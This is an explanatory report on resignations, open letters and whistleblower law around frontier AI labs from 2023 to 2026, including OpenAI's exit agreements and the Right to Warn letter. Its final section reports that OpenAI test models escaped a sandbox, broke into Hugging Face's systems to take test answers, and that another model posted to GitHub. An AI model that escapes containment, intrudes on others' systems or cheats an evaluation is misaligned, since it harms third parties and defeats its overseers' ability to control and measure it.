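# Resignations and open letters by AI company insiders, and how the public and lawmakers responded

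## What forms do insider warnings take, and what discourages them?

Since 2023, people who work on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have repeatedly warned the public that their industry is taking unacceptable risks. Some resigned to say so. Others kept their jobs and signed open letters or publicly agreed with a colleague who had just quit. Their fears range from misinformation and deeper inequality to AI systems that escape human control and cause human extinction. An insider warning is a public statement in which a current or former employee says that a company's work is dangerous or badly governed. The content of these warnings is much clearer than their effect, which could be public alarm, new laws, or only brief attention.

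The companies in question are frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable AI models. Their staff know things outsiders do not, mostly because they work with a model before its release and see the results of internal safety tests. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of 4 June 2024 usually called the Right to Warn letter, the employees who signed it wrote that the companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how likely various harms are. They added that the companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society.

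Outsiders cannot always tell which companies have trained the largest models. California law sets the threshold for a "frontier developer" at 10²⁶ computing operations to train a single model. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have crossed that threshold in January 2026.

### Five ways of objecting

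An employee who has come to think the work too dangerous has several courses open, and they differ in how much the public learns.

- Leaving silently: an engineer resigns over safety and tells her colleagues only that she needs a rest.
- Leaving with a public statement: Geoffrey Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 and said that he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI.
- Signing an open letter while employed: Neel Nanda put his name to the Right to Warn letter while working at Google DeepMind.
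- Endorsing a critic while employed: Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, replied in public that a colleague who had just quit was correct, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.
- Reporting to a regulator: lawyers for current and former OpenAI employees wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, to argue that the company's secrecy agreements broke securities rules, a step that LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes.

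Hinton's departure from Google was the first widely noticed case. His research on neural networks shaped many of today's AI products, and he had worked part-time at Google for a decade, according to CNN's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's 'dangers'*. He had once thought that general AI was decades away but no longer did. He worried that people would soon be unable to tell fake images from real ones, and that AI that writes and runs its own code might eventually wipe out humanity. When a *New York Times* article seemed to imply that he had left to criticise Google, he corrected it the same day. In his post, reproduced in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023), he wrote that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", which he said had "acted very responsibly".

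Hinton's post, the first prominent warning, did not accuse his employer of anything or complain of a gag clause. He described a softer constraint, that an employee has to consider how each public statement will affect the company. This probably applies to most senior staff. Later that month, two company heads, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, joined more than 350 others in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023).

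One person can use several of these forms in turn. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whom Hubinger endorsed, resigned in September 2026, six weeks after signing "Pacing the Frontier", a letter in which lab employees asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI development. His name appears in a copy of the signatory list saved on the day of publication (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The list also includes chief scientists, a recruiter and a public-sector account executive, and working at a lab does not by itself give a person access to safety tests.

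In everyday speech, nearly all of the five acts count as whistleblowing. *Caught Between Conscience and Career*, from POGO, a US government watchdog group, uses the word for disclosing breaches of public trust through internal channels, in public or as an anonymous source. The legal sense is narrower. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026) describes whistleblowers as, in general, employees who report misconduct or illegal activity by their employers. Each statute specifies who may report, about what, and to whom. A report that meets the conditions is a protected disclosure, meaning the law forbids the employer to retaliate for it.

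Of the five examples, only the letter to the SEC clearly fits. Leaving silently discloses nothing, and endorsing a critic usually adds an opinion but no new evidence of misconduct. Public statements and open letters mostly don't fit because the law usually protects reports to listed officials or superiors, not to the public. A few statutes do protect people who go to the public. A 1980 federal law, for example, covers employees of local school authorities who publicise asbestos problems in their buildings. California's general statute is the most important one for the labs because most of them have their headquarters there. It protects reports to a government agency or inside the company, so a complaint to a manager can count but a post on social media does not.

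The press uses the term "whistleblower" more loosely. The headline of Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, applies it to Coxon, although he told Mills in the interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was concerned about what competition would lead to.

### What keeps insiders quiet

Contracts are the first deterrent, since most employees sign them before they have anything to report. A confidentiality agreement forbids employees to share company information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticize the company, even if the criticism rests entirely on public facts. Technology employers often require broad confidentiality terms, LawAI notes, and very few people refuse a job because of them. Courts sometimes decline to enforce such terms against genuine whistleblowers, but an employee cannot know beforehand how a court will rule, and the prospect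 of a lawsuit deters people even when the company would lose.

Trade-secret law applies in addition to any contract. A trade secret is information that has economic value because a company keeps it secret, and lab researchers handle a good deal of it every day. Wrongful disclosure can lead to a civil suit or criminal charges. Since 2016, federal law has granted immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report a suspected violation of law.

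Equity can also discourage employees from speaking out. Labs pay staff partly in shares or rights to shares, which employees earn ("vest") over time. Coxon told Mills that Anthropic staff must stay six months before any of their equity vests. He left after four and gave up all of it. If he had waited two more months, he could have kept some. Unvested equity always gives worried employees this kind of reason to delay. They can normally keep vested equity when they leave, but an exit contract can make it depend on a promise of silence, as OpenAI's did until May 2024. Even without such a contract, former employees who hold shares lose money if their criticism hurts the company. Coxon pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

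The risk to their careers also discourages insiders from speaking out. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 whistleblowers in other industries, drawn at random from public lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020. Employers retaliated against 57 to 67% of them, and 43 to 57% suffered damage to their career prospects (the ranges reflect gaps in the record). Four received death threats. More than 40% had feared retaliation before they came forward. These rates do not apply directly to AI researchers, because the sample is small and consists of well-known people whose reports got through. They may be well known partly because they had a bitter fight with their employer. The sample also includes nobody who kept silent, so it cannot show how many people did so out of fear.

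Retaliation is also hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), which argues for stronger legal protection, reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell which account is true, and most of her former colleagues probably cannot either, so they have to decide what to risk without knowing whether she was punished for objecting. Employers can also retaliate without firing an employee, by suing them for defamation or opening an investigation into them. Laws against retaliation generally do not cover those tactics, according to *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the US House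 of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds.

Signatures give a rough idea of how cautious insiders are. Five of the 13 people behind the Right to Warn letter still worked at a lab, and four of those five, all at OpenAI, withheld their names. Two years later, only 267 of the 1,134 signers on akrolsmir's copy of "Pacing the Frontier" were anonymous, under a quarter. The letters differed too much for this comparison to show that fear had faded. The 2024 letter accused the companies of silencing their staff, while the 2026 letter asked for government help. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI had signed the later letter, so employees of those companies took little risk by adding their names. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the count had passed 1,200 by the next day.

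### A danger that breaks no law

The last obstacle is that the United States has no general federal statute protecting whistleblowers in private companies. Congress has legislated industry by industry, so one act protects railway workers who report hazardous safety conditions and another protects food processing workers. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds notes that technology workers have no statute of their own. By contrast, the federal Whistleblower Protection Act lets most civil servants report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety without identifying a broken law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) highlights this difference because private companies build most of the large models.

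Most state whistleblower laws, including California's general statute, protect only reports of legal violations. Many of the dangers that lab employees fear break no law, because legislators have not yet regulated them. The Right to Warn letter calls ordinary whistleblower protection insufficient for this reason.

Suppose a safety tester at a California lab finds that an unreleased model, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets round a model's safeguards), will help a user plan cyberattacks that could do tens of millions of dollars in damage. Her managers add safeguards that she thinks anyone could evade, and they keep the launch date. She can't name a law the company has broken. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe a similar case in which the company also misrepresents its test results in public. Even then, they considered it highly uncertain that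 the company had acted illegally under the law at the time.

If an AI employee is fired for telling her managers or a state agency about a danger that breaks no law, California's general whistleblower statute does not protect her. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, probably does not either, because its danger provision starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. She could go to the SEC if she can turn her worry into a securities matter, for example by showing that the company misled investors. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes AI staff as having to attempt this. Judge-made law also gives some protection to employees whose dismissal violates a clear public policy, and a court might extend it to her, but she would find out only after losing her job.

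Talking to a journalist would be legally riskier because she would breach her confidentiality agreement. If the test results are trade secrets, the federal immunity would not apply, because she would be disclosing them to the press and the conduct she described would be lawful. Her position would be better in New York, where whistleblower law covers significant harm to even a single person, according to LawAI. Illinois also protects good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public.

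The employee's remaining options are to stay quiet, or to resign and speak in general terms. A former employee who says that the labs are moving too fast reveals no secrets, but one who describes a particular test result may be sued. This is probably part of the reason so many insider warnings make broad claims about the danger but give few details.

### Main cases, 2023 to 2026

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least five notable departures or mass statements over safety between 2023 and September 2026. The main cases are these, along with the extinction statement, the Right to Warn letter and Hubinger's endorsement.

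| Date | Case | Form | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton announces his departure from Google | Departure with a statement | CNN |
| 30 May 2023 | One-sentence statement on extinction risk | Open letter, with lab chiefs among the signers | Goudarzi |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike leave OpenAI | Departures, Leike's with a critical statement | Lichtenberg |
| 4 June 2024 | Right to Warn letter | Open letter by current and former staff | Right to Warn letter |
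| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic | Departure with a statement | Lichtenberg |
| 28 July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" | Open letter by serving staff | Nolan |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic | Departure with a statement | Mills |
| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger backs Coxon | Endorsement while employed | Stanciuc |

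## What happened at OpenAI in May and June 2024?

The trouble at OpenAI began with a promise about computing power. On 5 July 2023 the company announced the Superalignment team, which would work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) stated that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and that nobody yet knew how to keep such a system from "going rogue". The team aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years.

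At the time, developers aligned their models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This stops working once the model does things its raters can't judge. Sutskever and Leike planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. Other AI systems would help people grade work too hard for them to grade alone. The team would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in a model's internal workings. Finally, it would train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its methods caught them.

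This work needed a great deal of computing power ("compute"), and OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. The pledge was looser than it sounded, because that compute would become a smaller share of the total as the company acquired more. The pledge was also for superintelligence alignment in general, which OpenAI expected many teams to work on, and not for the Superalignment team alone. In May 2024, a defender of the company could have argued that it still had three years to deliver.

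Half a dozen sources familiar with the team's work disagreed, telling Fortune (2024) that the team never received the promised compute. Some of these sources may have been close to Leike, so their account may not be fully independent of his. But Leike, who also complained of a shortage, had written the announcement with Sutskever and presumably knew what the company meant by it.

### Two departures, one polite and one not

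Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI. In a post on X, he praised the company's progress and said he was confident that its leaders would build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as a person across most tasks) that was safe and beneficial. He said only that he was moving on to a project that mattered to him personally. The post was notably warm given that Sutskever had sat on the board that fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board had said that Altman "was not consistently candid" with it. Altman returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to quit.

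*OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that Leike left within hours of Sutskever. Leike at first posted only that he had resigned, but on 17 May he gave his reasons. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quoted his statement that over the past years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to ...". OpenAI had unveiled a new model, GPT-4o, four days earlier. Leike also wrote that in recent months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for compute. *A Former OpenAI Leader Says Safety Has ‘Taken a Backseat’* (SecurityWeek) reported that he wanted the company to put more effort into preparing for the next generation of models.

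In his posts, Leike bluntly criticized how OpenAI divided its money, computing power and attention, but he did not name a product that it should have held back or a safety test that it had skipped. As the head of an underfunded team, he was well placed to observe the problem, but also likely to feel it more strongly than a neutral observer would. He joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month.

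OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team almost as soon as the team's leaders left, and said its other research groups would take over the work. This suggests that, within a year of announcing the team, OpenAI had stopped giving priority to research on controlling future, much more capable systems. A writer at Lawfare, a site on law and national security, thought the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. The facts don't establish that, because OpenAI had other staff working on the safety of its existing models, and a company can believe in a line of research and still organise it badly.

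The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI*, listed Sutskever and Leike among seven safety researchers known to have left in the previous six months. The others were Leopold Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov, William Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Lowe. Not all of them left in protest. OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner that April over an alleged leak. By his own account, he had earlier angered managers with a memo criticizing the company's security.

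### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

On the same Friday that Leike posted his reasons, Vox published a report by the journalist Kelsey Piper that changed how people read the other, quieter exits. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) described a secret agreement that OpenAI gave departing employees, a copy of which Piper had seen. According to the passage of her report that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, the agreement banned former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that the agreement existed would breach it.

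The papers became public a few days later. For someone who resigned in early 2024, the process went like this:

1. The employee gave notice. OpenAI replied with a letter confirming the last day of work, after which no more equity would vest.
2. The letter from OpenAI (2024) told anyone who held vested equity to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". (Units are shares in a holding company through which OpenAI staff own their equity.)
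3. The company sent the release, sometimes with a much shorter deadline. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the offer expired after seven days.
4. By signing, the leaver gave up nearly all legal claims against OpenAI, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing. The leaver also promised not to disparage the company and to keep the terms secret from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family.
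5. If the leaver later broke those promises, OpenAI could seek to recover the equity, along with its legal costs. An arbitrator in San Francisco would decide most disputes, and the loser would normally pay the winner's fees.

Under the agreement, departing employees gave up the right to sue or criticise OpenAI, and in return OpenAI let them keep equity they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that the threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

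Departing employees promised not to make disparaging or derogatory statements "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". This is a little narrower than the press summaries, and less than a ban on all criticism, but it is hard to think of a public safety warning about OpenAI that would clearly fall outside those words. The promise had no end date and no exception for true statements. It also protected OpenAI's officers, affiliates and equity holders, so, read literally, it could cover criticism of the company's investors.

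Signers of the release could still file charges with a federal or state agency, give it information and take part in its investigations. But for charges that the law did not let them waive, they gave up any money that an agency might recover for them. Lawyers later raised this kind of term with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Signers who wanted to warn the public had much less protection than those who went to a regulator.

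OpenAI's staff pressed former employees to sign the release quickly. When one asked for another week to review the papers with a lawyer, a company representative answered that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". Most signed. One man refused the first version and hired a lawyer, and OpenAI then stopped saying that he could lose his equity and said instead that he would be excluded from future tender offers, the occasional sales at which holders of a private company's shares can sell them for cash. Shares that the owner can't sell may be worth very little for years, so the new threat was about as strong as the old one.

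### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, left in April 2024 without signing. He told Piper that he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. According to TIME, he risked losing about $2 million in equity, which he estimated was around 85% of his family's net worth. He was free to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still barred him from publishing its secrets.

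Piper's report caused an uproar inside the company. The next day, 18 May, Altman apologised on X. He wrote that OpenAI had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and never would, whether or not people signed. He said he had not known about the clause and should have, and that the company was already changing its exit documents. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the clause dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

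On 22 May Vox published a second report, with documents that made this claimed ignorance harder to accept. Kwon had signed the letter that set the 60-day condition. On 10 April 2023 Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation papers, which let OpenAI cancel the vested equity of people who failed to sign a release. They also gave the company complete discretion to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and to decide who could sell in a tender offer. Vox asked how the clauses had got there without Altman's knowledge and did not get a direct answer. Altman's signature does not prove that he knew about the clauses, because chief executives sometimes sign long legal documents without reading them. But he had approved the terms, and OpenAI's staff were using them against former employees that same spring.

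The executives faced questions from staff at a meeting that day, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On 23 May OpenAI wrote to its former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, "regardless of whether you executed the agreement". The company also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from their existing non-disparagement promises, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

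Kokotajlo appears to have kept his equity, since the message of 23 May covered people who, like him, had not signed. Early reports that he had given the money up described what he believed at the time. Later reports tend to be worded more carefully. For example, 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed him on its podcast, described him as having risked millions. The outcome matters little for judging his sincerity, because he refused to sign several weeks before the company backed down and expected to lose the money.

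When OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, it made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. Senior employees are probably the most likely to negotiate such terms when they leave, and they may also have the most to disclose. OpenAI also did not promise that former employees who criticized it could sell their shares. A spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change.

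It was also unclear which former employees were now free to talk. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post from the weeks after the retreat, pointed out that few had publicly confirmed their release from non-disparagement agreements. It drew on an idea from internet privacy. Some companies used to publish a statement that they had never received a secret order for customer data, and would delete it if one arrived, so its disappearance told readers about an order the company could not disclose. Former OpenAI staff could similarly state, for as long as it was true, that no agreement stopped them from criticising the company.

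The threat of losing equity makes a polite exit from OpenAI before 23 May 2024 hard to interpret. Sutskever may have meant what he said in his farewell, but he may also have held back for legal, financial or personal reasons. No public document shows whether he signed the release. Leike's criticism is easier to interpret because the threat gave him a strong reason to keep it to himself.

### The Right to Warn letter

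On 4 June 2024, twelve days after the retreat, 13 insiders asked every frontier lab to give up such agreements in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, came from Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo, Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, who had all left OpenAI, signed by name. The other six OpenAI signers stayed anonymous, including two who had also left.

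Three well-known computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter, which made its argument more credible. Hinton had left Google a year earlier, and none of the three worked at a frontier lab, so they could not vouch for what the signers had seen at work.

The signers began by saying that AI could bring "unprecedented benefits" and that they hoped scientists, policymakers and the public could keep the risks under control. But they wrote that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" are not enough to change this. They did not name an example, but readers would have thought of OpenAI, where a nonprofit board oversaw a profit-making business. That board had tried to use its power in November 2023 and lost. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers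 saying?*, most employees sided with Altman, and their equity stood to be worth millions if the company kept growing as an ordinary startup.

The signers argued that because governments do not oversee the labs effectively, the public has to rely largely on current and former employees to hold the companies to account. Yet confidentiality agreements, they said, let those employees raise concerns only with the companies that may be failing to address them. The signers made four demands.

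They first wanted the labs to stop making or enforcing agreements that ban criticism over risk, and to stop punishing such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". "Hindering" covers shutting someone out of a share sale as well as cancelling their shares. OpenAI had already conceded much of this, but it had left the question of share sales open, and no other lab had to follow it.

The second demand was for a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the company's board, with regulators and with an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They would have to be able to check that nobody at the company could trace their reports, so a promise from human resources not to look up the sender would not be enough.

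Under the third, the labs would support a culture of open criticism. Staff could discuss risks from their employer's technology with the public as well as with the board, regulators and the independent body, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. A current researcher could then have written, for example, that she thought her company's safety team was too small for the models it planned to build.

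The fourth and most radical request was that the labs not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signers accepted that nobody should release such information unnecessarily, and that employees should first use a good anonymous channel once one existed. Until then, they wrote, employees should remain free to take their concerns to the public.

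### The replies and the objections

OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was needed, and already had an anonymous hotline for employees. Google declined to comment. OpenAI's response did not meet the signers' demand for a route to regulators and outside experts, because the company ran the hotline itself. OpenAI later changed its internal policies.

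The signers disclosed no specific hazard in their letter, such as a model with dangerous capabilities or a failure in a company's testing. The press coverage was more accusatory. The New York Times' *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, published the same day, described nine current and former OpenAI employees who accused the company of "recklessness and secrecy" and of putting profit and growth first. Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected that the insiders had still made almost no specific allegations.

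The main exception came from Kokotajlo, who told the Times that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft denied this at first but confirmed it after the story ran. The episode supports the signers' view that outsiders learn about broken safety procedures only when an insider talks. It is weak evidence of catastrophic danger, since the early model does not seem to have caused serious harm.

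Platformer's objection is fair as a comment on the evidence, because the 4 June letter gave readers who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe no new reason to believe it. The objection is weaker as a criticism of the signers. All of them were probably under confidentiality agreements like Kokotajlo's, and they were asking for permission to give the details their critics found lacking. They could also point to the exit papers, which were public and confirmed that at least one leading lab had used its employees' own earnings to keep them quiet.

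Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, supported some form of whistleblower protection but thought the letter was a serious mistake. He argued that if safety staff claimed the right to publish confidential material whenever they felt morally obliged to, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Safety researchers, whom the letter was supposed to help, would then know less about the company's plans and have less influence over them.

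The letter's wording strengthens this worry. The signers made an exception for trade secrets when they asked for open criticism, but not when they asked for a right to share confidential information as a last resort. They also did not say who would decide that other processes had failed, so an employee who thought the board had dismissed her concerns could decide that herself. If she then publicly described a working jailbreak, competitors and criminals could read it too.

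The letter can be read more narrowly. The signers asked only that employees be free to report their "concerns" while no proper channel exists, and those concerns need not include secrets. The labs could also have reduced the problem by setting up the anonymous channel, because the signers had agreed that employees would then have to try it before going public.

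## What did insiders say from late 2024 to August 2026?

After the Right to Warn letter, insiders talked less about OpenAI and more about a race that no single company could stop. In 2024, most of the insiders who spoke out had already left OpenAI or spoke anonymously. By July 2026, they included a chief executive and several chief scientists who were staying in their jobs.

In October 2024, Miles Brundage warned in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. He had worked at OpenAI for more than six years, most recently advising its executives and board on how to prepare for AGI. By readiness he meant being able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and for general benefit. He doubted that OpenAI's leaders would find his assessment controversial.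 He treated whether the labs and the world were on track to be ready when AGI arrives as a separate question, which he thought would depend on safety culture, regulation and how hard the technical problems turned out to be.

Brundage did not leave OpenAI in protest, and he still recommended it as an employer, especially for people who wanted to work on safety. His complaint was that the limits on what he could publish had become too tight for him, though he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's own. He also expected to be more persuasive from outside, because when employees say AI is advancing fast, people often dismiss it as hype. Leaving meant he would no longer see the newest models, but he thought the public evidence was enough to justify urgency. If he was right, inside access is less important to this kind of warning than it first appears.

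OpenAI split up Brundage's AGI Readiness team when he left. Some of its projects went to a new Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam, the researcher who had criticised the Right to Warn letter. By February 2026 OpenAI had disbanded that team too, according to a Platformer report cited by CNN (2026). Rosie Campbell, who had worked on frontier policy, left soon after Brundage and told colleagues she could no longer see a place for such work at the company.

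Steven Adler, a safety researcher, called the race to AGI a "very risky gamble" in posts on X reported in January 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). He wondered whether humanity would last long enough for him to raise a family. "No lab has a solution to AI alignment today," he wrote, and he argued that faster racing made it less likely that anyone would find one in time. Vice quoted him as saying the labs were stuck in a "really bad equilibrium", in which even a lab that wanted to be responsible had to speed up because others could cut corners to catch up.

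In game theory, an equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing course alone. Suppose two labs can each develop AI carefully or fast. If its rival is careful, a lab gains customers by going fast. If its rival goes fast, a careful lab falls behind and the world is hardly any safer. So both go fast, even if both would prefer that both were careful. Labs also cannot check one another's safety work, Brundage had said, so each tends to assume that the others are cutting corners, which makes the problem worse. The argument is weaker if being careful puts a lab at little disadvantage, or if a lab can persuade its rivals to follow its example.

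Others who left did criticise OpenAI. Suchir Balaji, a researcher who had left in August 2024 after nearly four years, publicly accused it of breaking copyright law in training its models. Fortune (2024) noted that his account appeared on the day Brundage announced his departure. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, told colleagues before quitting that OpenAI was turning his team into a propaganda arm and discouraging research on AI's harms, according to Landymore in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*.

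OpenAI could have addressed Balaji's concern by changing its training data and Cunningham's by publishing the research. Addressing Adler's would have required other labs to act too, because he argued that a lab acting alone would only fall behind. This makes a warning like his more serious, but also more comfortable for an employer, who can agree with all of it without changing anything.

### Sharma and Hitzig

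Two researchers left rival companies on 9 February 2026 and explained their departures in very different ways. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, posted his farewell letter to colleagues on X and reprinted it later that week in *Why I Left Anthropic*. Its most widely quoted line was "The world is in peril." In the next sentence, which was quoted less often, he attributed the peril to "a whole series of interconnected crises" as well as AI and bioweapons.

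Sharma's letter was mostly warm towards Anthropic. He praised his colleagues' sincerity and listed work he was proud of, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and a study of why chatbots flatter their users. He criticised the company in one sentence, writing that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, in society and at Anthropic, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He gave no example of a decision that had gone wrong. He planned to write, and perhaps take a degree in poetry.

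A footnote partly explains the vagueness. Sharma had written about these pressures in more detail in two internal documents, one on planning for high-risk worlds and the other on strengthening Anthropic's safety mission through transparency and accountability. He wanted to share them but said confidentiality agreements prevented him. A regulator with the right powers could ask for the documents, or Anthropic could publish them. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether Sharma was describing ordinary office compromises or something worse.

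Anthropic thanked Sharma for his work but told CNN that he was not the head of safety or in charge of its broader safeguards. This is consistent with the title CNN had used, since someone can lead a safeguards research team without running the company's safeguards. Sharma claimed no title in his letter. But the correction matters to readers who thought the person responsible for Anthropic's safety had lost hope in it.

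Zoë Hitzig had spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how it built and priced its models. She explained her resignation in a guest essay in The New York Times on 11 February, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit", as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reported. OpenAI had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT that week. In the essay, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted, she objected to building advertising on what users had told a chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs. They had confided in it, she wrote, partly because they thought it had no ulterior motive. She did not object to advertising itself, because she saw that AI is expensive to run and that ad revenue can keep it available to people who cannot pay.

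OpenAI had promised to label the ads clearly, keep them at the bottom of answers and not let them influence responses. Hitzig expected the company to keep these promises in the first version of the ads but break them in later versions, because advertising revenue would give it a strong reason to override its own rules. She cited Facebook, which had let users vote on policy changes and promised them control of their data, but later abandoned both under financial pressure from advertisers.

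She also proposed alternatives. Businesses that use AI to replace skilled labour could pay a surcharge to fund free access for everyone else, much as American telecom carriers pay into a fund for rural telephone service. OpenAI could accept a board that includes independent experts and user representatives and has binding authority over the use of conversations for advertising. Users' data could instead belong to a cooperative with a legal duty to act for them.

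Hitzig gave readers far more to check. Anyone could confirm that the ads existed and compare OpenAI's promises with what appeared on screen. It is harder to establish whether ads influence the answers, but researchers could put the same questions to many accounts with and without ads and compare the results. Outsiders could not see which parts of a conversation OpenAI used to choose an ad. Her prediction also needs a clearer definition of a broken promise. In January, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo had suggested that users might soon be able to ask an ad questions directly before buying. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* treated this as a step towards ads inside the answers, but OpenAI could label such an ad and keep it separate from the answers.

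Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* was more favorable to Hitzig's essay for similar reasons, contrasting a real and imminent problem with Sharma's unnamed crisis. But her claims were easier to check partly because her evidence was already public, and an outsider who knew Facebook's history could have written much of the essay. Sharma pointed to things that only insiders could know, and he could not show them.

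The same week, two co-founders of xAI quit within 24 hours without giving a clear reason, and Elon Musk said the company had reorganised. Manthorpe (2026), in *Do the latest AI resignations actually mean the world is in 'peril'?*, observed that people often take any researcher's move as a signal, even when the researcher says nothing. CNN grouped the xAI exits with Sharma's and Hitzig's in a story about people sounding the alarm, though neither co-founder had said anything that showed they were worried about safety.

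### Test models that reached real systems

In July 2026 the companies themselves published the kind of detail that most insider warnings had lacked. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a security incident notice that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped an isolated test environment. The models then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took the answers to the test. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI's staff contacted it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that, the day before the notice, OpenAI had described a separate case in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

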